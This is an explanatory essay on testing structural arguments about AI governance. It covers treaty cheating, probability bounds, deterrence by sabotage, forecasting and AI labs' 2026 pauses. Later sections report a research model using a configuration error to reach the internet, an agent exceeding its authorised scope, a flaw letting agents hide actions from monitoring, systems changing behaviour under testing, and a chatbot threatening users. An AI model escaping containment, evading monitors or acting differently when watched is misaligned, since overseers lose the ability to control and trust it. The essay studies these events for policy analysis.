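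The other parties would need much closer monitoring to protect themselves against a reckless government. In the same worked case, inspectors take 31 months on average to find a secret project. By the paper's formula, they would have to find it in about 5 months on average to cut the cheater's chance of success to 10%, which would take roughly six times as much monitoring. States would have to pay for this, and each would join only if the agreement was still worth more to it than the race. Even then, *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that mutual cheating remains an equilibrium, so the countermodel proves only that a lasting agreement is possible.

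Detection also has to have consequences to deter anyone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what those consequences must be. If the other parties would only protest, the penalty in the example might be closer to 5 than to 50, and then even certain detection wouldn't deter a state that gains 10 by cheating. Weak penalties may be a better argument against AI treaties than hidden data centres, which critics usually cite.

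People often respond to a countermodel by reading the premise so broadly that it becomes trivial. Another argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness, so we should work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. As a possible counterexample, they describe researchers who each act reasonably but whose combined results are dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. Swoboda and colleagues answer that by this standard every technological disaster comes from human failings, so the premise is true but no longer helps anyone decide what to work on.

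The claim that a party cheats whenever it expects to benefit can be defended against counterexamples in the same way. If a government passes up an obvious chance to cheat, a defender can say that it must have valued its reputation more than the gain. This makes the claim true by definition, so we can no longer use it to predict that any particular government will cheat.

### Does the argument prove too much?

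An argument that would also prove something false must have a fault. To test the cheating argument this way, we can replace "AI" with "nuclear tests in the atmosphere". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned these in 1963. Each of them could have learned something from a secret test, so by the argument the ban should have failed, but none of the three has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since.

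Supporters of AI treaties often cite such precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about one proposed treaty, mentions the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A defender of the cheating argument can reasonably reply that atmospheric tests are easy to detect and that one extra test wouldn't have won the Cold War, while a secret lead in AI might be decisive. But the original argument included neither difference, and adding them limits its conclusion to agreements whose violations are hard to detect and give the cheater a decisive lead. The conclusion might not apply to an agreement that limited only very large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on an analysis suggesting that inspectors could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which are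 powerful AI chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, though, and researchers have done little work on states that actively hide their facilities.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows why the meaning of "last" matters. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The convention lasted in the sense that it remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it didn't stop the worst cheater. The claim that secret cheating can make a treaty ineffective is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that no treaty can last.

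The test ban's success doesn't show that an AI treaty would succeed, because judging how closely the two resemble each other requires historical evidence.

### Adding up the doubt

Premises about governments are rarely certain, so we need to know how their uncertainty affects the conclusion. Call the doubt about a statement 1 minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the basic theorem: in a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. In other words,

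probability of the conclusion ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where d₁ to dₙ are the doubts about the n premises.

Edgington explains this with two broken matches lying lengthwise in a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long, and the matches are 0.9 and 0.8 units long. Together they measure 1.7 units, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two statements have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%. A conclusion that follows from the two together is therefore at least 70% probable. Each further premise lowers this minimum by at most the probability that the premise is false.

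| Number of premises | Probability of each | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion | Chance that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 59% |
| 6 | 95% | 70% | 74% |
| 6 | 80% | 0% | 26% |

So six premises that each look quite likely may not guarantee anything about the conclusion. That is close to the typical number of premises, since the median argument in the podcast study has five. A lottery with a million tickets and one winner is an extreme case. For each ticket, the statement "this ticket won't win" is almost certain, but together these statements imply that nobody wins, which is false.

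The 26% in the table is the chance that all six premises are true. It is not the probability of the conclusion, which might be true for some other reason. For example, a treaty could collapse because a new government dislikes it, even if nobody ever cheats. The 26% also assumes that the premises are independent. The figure would be 80% if the six were always true or false together, and it could be zero if they tended to be false in different circumstances.

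We also shouldn't add up the doubts when either premise is enough to support the conclusion. Suppose inspectors will find a secret data centre if either satellites or informants reveal it, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. Adding the two 20% doubts guarantees only a 60% chance that inspectors find it. But since either source is enough, the chance is at least 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined theorem that gives less weight to premises that others can replace. Here each doubt counts half, which gives a minimum of 80%.

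Dividing an argument into more premises can make it look weaker than it is. A premise that someone would give 95% lowers the guarantee by 5 points, but if they split it into three and cautiously give each part 90%, the guarantee falls by 30. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. The pessimists may simply have spelled out more of their reasoning, so this difference isn't a reason to believe them less.

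To illustrate the cheating argument with invented numbers, suppose we are 95% sure that some party would benefit from undetected cheating, 60% sure that no inspections and penalties would deter it, 80% sure that a party would then cheat, and 75% sure that this would end the limits for good. The doubts of 5%, 40%, 20% and 25% add up to 90%, so the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 10% likely. If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is about 34%. Someone who became certain that inspections and penalties can't work would raise the guaranteed minimum to 50%. Anyone who claims that no agreement *can* last needs all four probabilities to be close to 100% for every possible agreement.

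### Naming what would defeat it

A defeat condition is a finding, named in advance, that would make the argument's author give up the conclusion or a premise. Naming one takes no new data, but it prevents the author from reinterpreting a premise after the data come in. For the cheating argument, the conditions might be:

| Premise | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Some party would benefit if nobody caught it | Every government with the means concludes that a secret project would endanger its own country more than it would help |
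| Inspections and penalties can't deter cheating | In trials, inspectors find hidden data centres so often that, with penalties the parties have already agreed, cheating would lose on average |
| A party cheats whenever it expects to benefit | Records show governments turning down cheating plans that their own advisers expected to pay |
| Cheating ends the limits for good | A state gets caught, stops, and the other parties keep to the agreement |

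The conclusion itself needs to state what would prove it false, and by when. "No agreement can last" is untestable because its author can always say that the collapse is still to come. A testable version is "No agreement will limit AI training for more than ten years", which a single longer-lasting agreement would disprove.

Supporters of treaties should also state a defeat condition. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists its own drawbacks, including the loss of America's technological lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets, but a list of drawbacks isn't a defeat condition. A supporter could state one by saying, for example, that the plan would be hopeless if a test team could hide a large data centre from inspectors nine times out of ten.

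Research papers on AI safety show a similar gap. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that researchers treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive serious attempts to refute them, and register their hypotheses before they start. In a pilot check of ten papers, nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers classified by one person are weak evidence about a whole field, but they suggest that researchers find it easier to admit uncertainty than to have someone else try to refute their claims.

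### Can people agree on whether an objection works?

These tests require judgement, for example about whether a countermodel is relevant. If experts' judgements mostly followed their opinions about AI, the tests would be of little use. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual, such as whether people have free will, if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. "Will this treaty last?" is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on the conceptual question of what would count as lasting.

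The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- centrality: how much the text depends on the claims that the critique attacks
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of the critique is true
- clarity: how well a careful reader can tell what it means
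- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall quality

A critique's damage to an argument is its centrality times its strength. If it scores 0.5 on both, someone who fully believed the text should lose a quarter of their confidence. In another of the rubric's examples, the argument in a text is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique of X alone has a centrality of 1/3, because refuting X would lower the probability of Z by a third, from 75% to 50%.

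One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts. The first is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The text concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique said the first premise already contains an "ought". It scored between 0 and 0.05 overall, because that premise only reports what she believes. Another critique, which scored between 0.95 and 1, pointed out that calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well.

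To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Each rater's scores differed from the final group average by an average of 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. These differences are slightly understated because each rater's own scores are part of the group average. Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters agreed closely on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about its conclusion.

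Three large disagreements remained. One was about the critique that a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose government removed their legs. Raters gave it overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison.

The results show that a few careful people can apply a common standard to arguments even when they disagree about the answers, but not that the standard leads to the truth. One person, Cooper, rated nearly all of the critiques, most of them without a second rater, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more. Raters can also agree when they all overlook the same thing. For example, they may all rate the objections to a treaty argument as weak without having seen the one that would refute it.

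Cooper and colleagues also tested how well language models could rank critiques of the same text. The best, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing and 0.158 for the much older GPT-3.5. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The newest models in the test date from August 2025, so current ones may do better. The good scores may overstate the models' ability, because the long critiques the team wrote were almost always strong, and a model could score well by recognising their style. One of the better models, Claude Opus 4, gave 0.9 to the failed critique about Aunt Dahlia.

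### Where opponents actually disagree

When two people reach opposite conclusions, writing out both arguments can show which premise they disagree about. Koçak and colleagues did this for thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments from the podcast. They sorted premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

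About 40% of the root disagreements over whether AI threatens humanity's existence concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. Only 19% concerned present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements concerned forecasts. On AI companions, by contrast, more data on loneliness wouldn't settle the disagreement. The founder of a companion app argued that talking to AI reduces loneliness. A neuroscientist didn't dispute the founder's measurements but doubted that comfort from a machine was the good she had set out to measure.

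These figures describe the guests of one podcast, most of whom never debated each other. Language models did most of the analysis, including deciding which disagreements were roots. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, but they reviewed only the extraction. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced their disagreement about AI risk to causes and forecasts. Those experts hardly moved closer to agreement, so finding the disputed premise doesn't mean anyone will give it up.

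In one of the reconstructed pairs, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep AI's dangers manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Yampolskiy's argument relies on an unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That is plausible, but it applies equally to the software in passenger jets, which most people consider safe enough to fly in. Yampolskiy can accept this, because he claims only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which is also true of jets. He thinks AI is different because a single failure could leave no chance to recover. LeCun expects failures to remain recoverable because there will be many AI systems controlled by many different parties,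 and neither man can settle that disagreement by checking the other's logic.

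## How can history, experiments and events test a structural argument?

Researchers can test a structural argument against observations long before anyone knows whether its conclusion is true. Its bridge premises are claims about the world as it is now, and its reasoning usually includes intermediate steps that should be observable early. For example, one premise of the argument that competition will erode AI safety is that careful companies lose customers to careless ones, which sales records could confirm or contradict. One intermediate step is that companies cut their safety tests short when a rival catches up, which dated test logs could show. If neither turned out to be true, there would be strong reason to doubt the argument.

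### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists who study a single case closely, such as the outbreak of one war, classify tests of a hypothesis by how much passing or failing can prove. Failing a hoop test refutes the hypothesis, but passing proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms the hypothesis, while failing weakens it only slightly.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, illustrates both tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer named Straker is killed. Simpson was carrying a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test and remains a suspect. Someone had also drugged the stable boy's supper, which a maid had brought to the stable. Collier treats this as a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the drugging began in Straker's household.

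Bayes' theorem shows how the two tests differ. Suppose we are 50% sure that a company released a model early because a rival was about to release one. With invented probabilities, the tests might look like this:

| Evidence | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Confidence if we find it | Confidence if we look and don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: managers knew of the rival's plan | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
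| Smoking gun: a memo orders staff to skip tests to beat the rival | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The missing memo hardly matters because few companies would write one.

The kind of test a finding provides also depends on how we word the hypothesis and what we assume. Simpson was timid, and the killing was savage. His timidity proves him innocent if timid men never commit savage murders. If they rarely do, it is only what Collier calls a straw in the wind, a clue that shifts our opinion slightly. Similarly, a single safety delay can refute the claim that no company ever delays a product for safety, but not the claim that companies are reluctant to delay.

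### Does governance need minds of similar ability?

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume, without having needed to say so, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because their own economists can follow what it does. If an AI system far more capable than any person held public authority, perhaps nobody could follow what it did well enough to hold it to account.

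Rost sets six requirements for such an authority, illustrates each with an existing institution, and then applies them to an imagined superintelligent one:

| Requirement | Existing institution | What Rost finds there | With a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending | A court let judges use it only as advice, with warnings | Fails, and needs new theory |
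| Accountability: it must explain itself and can face consequences | Central banks | Legislators can question bankers and replace them | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | They gave up power while others could hold them to it | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere | European Commission | Courts, parliament and member states check it imperfectly | Fails, and needs new theory |
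| Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' right to object to EU drafts | The Commission can go ahead anyway | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience: one failure doesn't bring down the rest | Financial regulation after 2008 | More safeguards, but weak enforcement | Fails, but better design might help |

The imagined authority has a limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People have a legal right to override it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes the authority tries to do its job, so the four failures don't depend on a hostile AI.

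Rost's most useful claim is that the safeguards would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to a legislature that can replace its head. With a superintelligent authority, people would need the same ability to follow its reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions, and they might lack that ability. If three independent checks each miss an abuse 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the checks all depend on one ability that fails 20% of the time, all three miss the abuse 20% of the time.

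Rost also answers the objection that the result is circular. According to this objection, the requirements come from theories written for citizens who can understand their rulers, so an AI defined as beyond understanding was bound to fail them. He first replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which they wouldn't if he had rigged the requirements. This shows that the requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but the objection was about the superintelligent one. His better reply is that the failure is informative because it exposes the theories' hidden assumption that citizens can understand their rulers.

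History can't test that assumption directly, since Rost says it has always held. The nearest cases involve people who can't judge those who decide for them. Someone with advanced dementia can't check a guardian's accounts, so a court does. This suggests that the governed don't all have to understand the governor, provided somebody capable and independent does. Rost allows for this when he says that several superintelligent systems checking each other might change his results, though people would then need a reason to trust the checkers.

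### Thirty-six ratings by one person

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for early signs of the same problem in six existing arrangements. The roles are reversed here, with people overseeing the AI systems. Rost rates each arrangement on each requirement as strong, adequate, strained or failing, and orders the arrangements by how far the AI's abilities exceed the overseers'. Rost includes the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, because people often propose it as a model for AI, but leaves it out of the ordering.

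| Requirement | Sentencing software | US regulation of medical AI (FDA) | EU AI Act | IAEA | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
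| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Without the IAEA, the number of strained or failing ratings from left to right is 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. This apparent trend is hard to attribute to capability because the most capable systems also have the youngest and weakest institutions. The FDA has regulated since 1906 and can order recalls, while the companies' promises date from 2023 and nobody can enforce them. Rost admits that ordering the cases by how mature their institutions are would fit about as well, and that the trend depends heavily on the companies' promises.

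Rost also reports that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. He suggests that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding it, but must understand it to justify or contest a decision. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Leaving out the IAEA again, legitimacy and non-domination are each strained or failing in four of the five cases, resilience in three and corrigibility in two. Rost calls the EU's resilience rating borderline, and if another rater lowered it to strained, resilience would tie with legitimacy and non-domination.

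Rost acknowledges these weaknesses. He notes that the framework and the ratings have the same author, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses. He wants independent raters to repeat the work, with a statistical model of their disagreements like the one used by V-Dem, a project in which experts rate the world's democracies. Several raters would show whether the ratings are reliable, but they couldn't separate weak institutions from capable AI, because even perfect agreement on all 36 ratings would leave the two correlated. Rost needs different cases to separate them, such as a strong regulator in charge of very capable systems.

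He also names findings that would count against his argument. One would be an arrangement for highly capable AI in which accountability and corrigibility stay strong. Another would be a low-capability case where legitimacy and non-domination fail first. Sentencing software already comes close to this second case. It predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers, yet its legitimacy and non-domination are strained while its corrigibility and resilience are adequate.

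His best prediction is about how a system reacts to being watched. If he is right, people can govern a powerful climate model by requiring its owner to disclose how it works, but disclosure will fail with a less capable system that notices tests and changes its behaviour. Researchers could test this without waiting for superintelligence.

### Would threats of sabotage work like nuclear deterrence?

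Other arguments use historical analogies as evidence. The best-known is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred the nuclear powers from attacking each other, and say it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

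For the comparison to hold, at least five premises have to carry over:

1. Each state can tell when a rival is getting dangerously close.
2. It can stop the rival's project by sabotage.
3. It is willing to, and the rival knows it.
4. The prospect of sabotage is bad enough to stop the rival from trying.
5. Sabotage doesn't set off a larger war.

Critics have concentrated on the first premise. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states could miss a real breakthrough, or could launch an attack because of a false alarm. Satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to detect a better algorithm. A defender can reply that the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and that a state can act on suspicion. But acting on suspicion makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy.

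In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI concluded that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is that nobody knows how long before superintelligence it would become too late to intervene safely. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a training run becomes dangerous gradually, if at all.

The fourth premise hides a bigger difference. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment, and sabotage mostly takes away the prize. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage would cost it 10 in wrecked equipment. If the chance of sabotage is x, the state expects to gain

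100(1 − x) − 10x

which is positive unless x is above about 91%. If the penalty were 1,000, as nuclear retaliation might be, a chance of about 9% would be enough. So a rival that relies on sabotage alone has to be almost certain to succeed. It can do with less if the builder also fears a wider war, but then that fear does most of the deterring.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer match than the Cold War stand-off, because they also aimed to stop a rival from getting a weapon. Their history casts doubt on the second and third premises. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never attacked the Soviet programme. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but historians who have studied Iraqi records argue that Iraq then put more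 effort into a secret weapons programme.

The claim that a great power will always attack to stop a rival from getting a decisive weapon therefore fails its hoop test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that superintelligence would be more frightening than a bomb, since it might end the rivalry for good. That may be true, but nuclear history can't support it, because it is a claim about how superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons.

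### Reading the future off a curve

Many forecasts of AI treat the whole history of technology as evidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the dispute between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three other questions:

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could we recognise it?
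- How far back, and how far ahead, should a forecast look?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stall?

The dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how much depends on the third. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks new technologies keep taking over, so progress as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks overall progress follows an S-curve too, and that we are somewhere in the middle of it.

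Past data can barely separate these views. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every decade, while another starts the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. After five decades, the first has reached 32 and the second about 31. After ten, they are at 1,024 and about 506. With ordinary measurement errors, someone who has data from only the first five decades can't tell which curve the quantity is following.

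Fisher and Severini conclude that the answers to the three questions "are not liable to scientific proof". This is too pessimistic for the third question, because some of their own examples are tests. In two of them, someone drew a numerical prediction from history and it failed. The historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal production, predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States has passed 90%.

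A real trend may also not be enough to support a forecast. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, may halve about every 13 years. Progress can still hold steady if research effort doubles every 13 years, or grows by about 5.5% a year. We can't tell from the earlier record whether AI can supply that effort.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in the inevitability of AGI could help to bring it about, because states and companies that believe it have a strong reason to compete to get there first. This is itself a structural argument, and the step from belief to competition is testable. Companies whose leaders expect AGI soon should take more risks to be first than similar companies whose leaders don't. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found AI companies, so the comparison would have to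 allow for that.

### What can a role-playing game show?

Researchers can't observe a full AI race in advance, but they can ask people to act one out. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, deciding what to develop and how to deal with each other, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games run over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

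These findings are better evidence about people than a race model is, because nobody programmed the players to maximise anything. Players can also reveal a missing premise by thinking of a move that the designers didn't. For instance, if players kept an agreement going by exchanging staff, that would refute the claim that only inspections can keep one going.

But the game's designers decided how dangerous the technology was and how much an advantage was worth. If a lead in the game brings great power and safety work takes time, players will feel the pressure that the race models assume, so the game can't show whether real companies face the same pressure. The lessons also come from the facilitators' own experience, with no comparison group that played under different rules.

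More games wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose players failed to cooperate in 20 games, and all 20 ended badly. We could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such games would end well without cooperation, but this estimate would apply only to games with these rules and this kind of player. A more informative experiment would change one rule, such as whether customers reward safe products, and randomly assign groups to the two versions.

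### Did competing AI companies slow down in 2026?

People often infer from race models that competing developers will not slow down alone, and events in 2026 tested this conclusion unusually directly. It can mean that no developer delays its work for safety unless something also holds its rivals back, or that competition makes such delays rarer and shorter.

Events early in the year supported both claims. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to a smoking gun for the claim about pressure, because the policy makes a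 safety decision depend on competitors' progress.

Some AI companies slowed down after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement, so, unlike in Formula 1, nobody could enforce the slowdown.

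Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Endorsements are easy to make, but OpenAI soon stopped training again. It paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

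Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

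The clearest case came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that the delay was six weeks and that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. It took these steps less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please.

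| Event in 2026 | "No developer slows down alone" | "Competition pushes against slowing down" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause | Fits | Strong support |
| OpenAI pauses training after incidents | Counts against | Little information |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Counts against | Little information |
| Anthropic delays training without an incident | Refutes, if the company's account is true | Shows that the pressure can lose |

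Defenders of the universal claim can say that six weeks isn't slowing down, especially as Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. But a claim that only a much longer delay could refute is a different claim, and 2026 didn't test it. They can also say that Anthropic wasn't alone, because its rivals had endorsed a slower pace in September, but nothing bound those rivals to it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes OpenAI's answer to Amodei a few hours later as a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, which isn't the same as delaying OpenAI's own training.

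The third way is to doubt the motive. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) had already asked in September whether the calls for a slowdown were a safety pause or a strategic retreat. A company might announce a delay to a training run it wasn't ready to start, or want stricter laws because they would burden smaller rivals. So far, the public has only Anthropic's word that it could have started the run in November. Internal plans from before the decision could settle this, and outside evaluators working inside the company might be able to see them.

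Even with these doubts, the universal claim is hard to defend, because it is true only if every one of these delays has some other explanation. The claim about pressure is much harder to judge. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, which could be because competition hurried the company back to work or because the repairs took that long. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have made commercial sense, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

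Amodei seems to believe the pressure is real. He called the delays costly and, according to UA.News, argued that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can ensure every company complies. These statements fit the claim about pressure, but a company that had slowed down for other reasons would also want its rivals to slow down.

The November delay may even be consistent with the February policy. If Anthropic thought it had a significant lead, it could wait, much as the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause while the follower sprints. A better test would be a delay by a company that knows it is behind. Amodei has said he will extend the pause if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. If a rival overtakes Anthropic before then and Anthropic still extends the pause, that would be good evidence that the pressure is weaker than the race models suggest. If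 Anthropic starts training on time, we'd need to know whether it had met its own standard or lowered it.

Counting announced pauses can't measure competitive pressure, because companies rarely announce the delays they decide against. The most useful records would list each request by safety staff for more time, the answer they got, and how close the nearest rival was.

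## How much weight should governments give such arguments?

A structural argument can be enough to justify a cheap measure that a government can undo, especially one that produces evidence. It is rarely enough on its own to justify an expensive or lasting restriction, which also requires at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is and how much the restriction would reduce it.

Governments often have to decide before they have strong evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence and AI suddenly improves, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps the term.

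In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Most people agree with that in general terms, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts and whether reasoning about the future counts as evidence.

### Does a demand for evidence favour some risks?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government which insists on strong evidence will neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

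A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because if each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 63% of the time.

Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and fossil fuels as historical precedents. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both statements next to a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

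The resemblance shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but the tobacco case is a poor match for AI catastrophe. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the industry was denying a harm that doctors had measured. Opponents of SB 1047 were asking for evidence of a harm that nobody had observed. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted warming from physics before they could detect it. But delay turned out badly in both cases, so they can't show a government how often similar warnings turn out to be wrong, which it would need to know.

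The stronger part of their argument doesn't depend on history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Regulators who know little about an ingredient may have reason to postpone banning it, but their ignorance is a reason to require the label.

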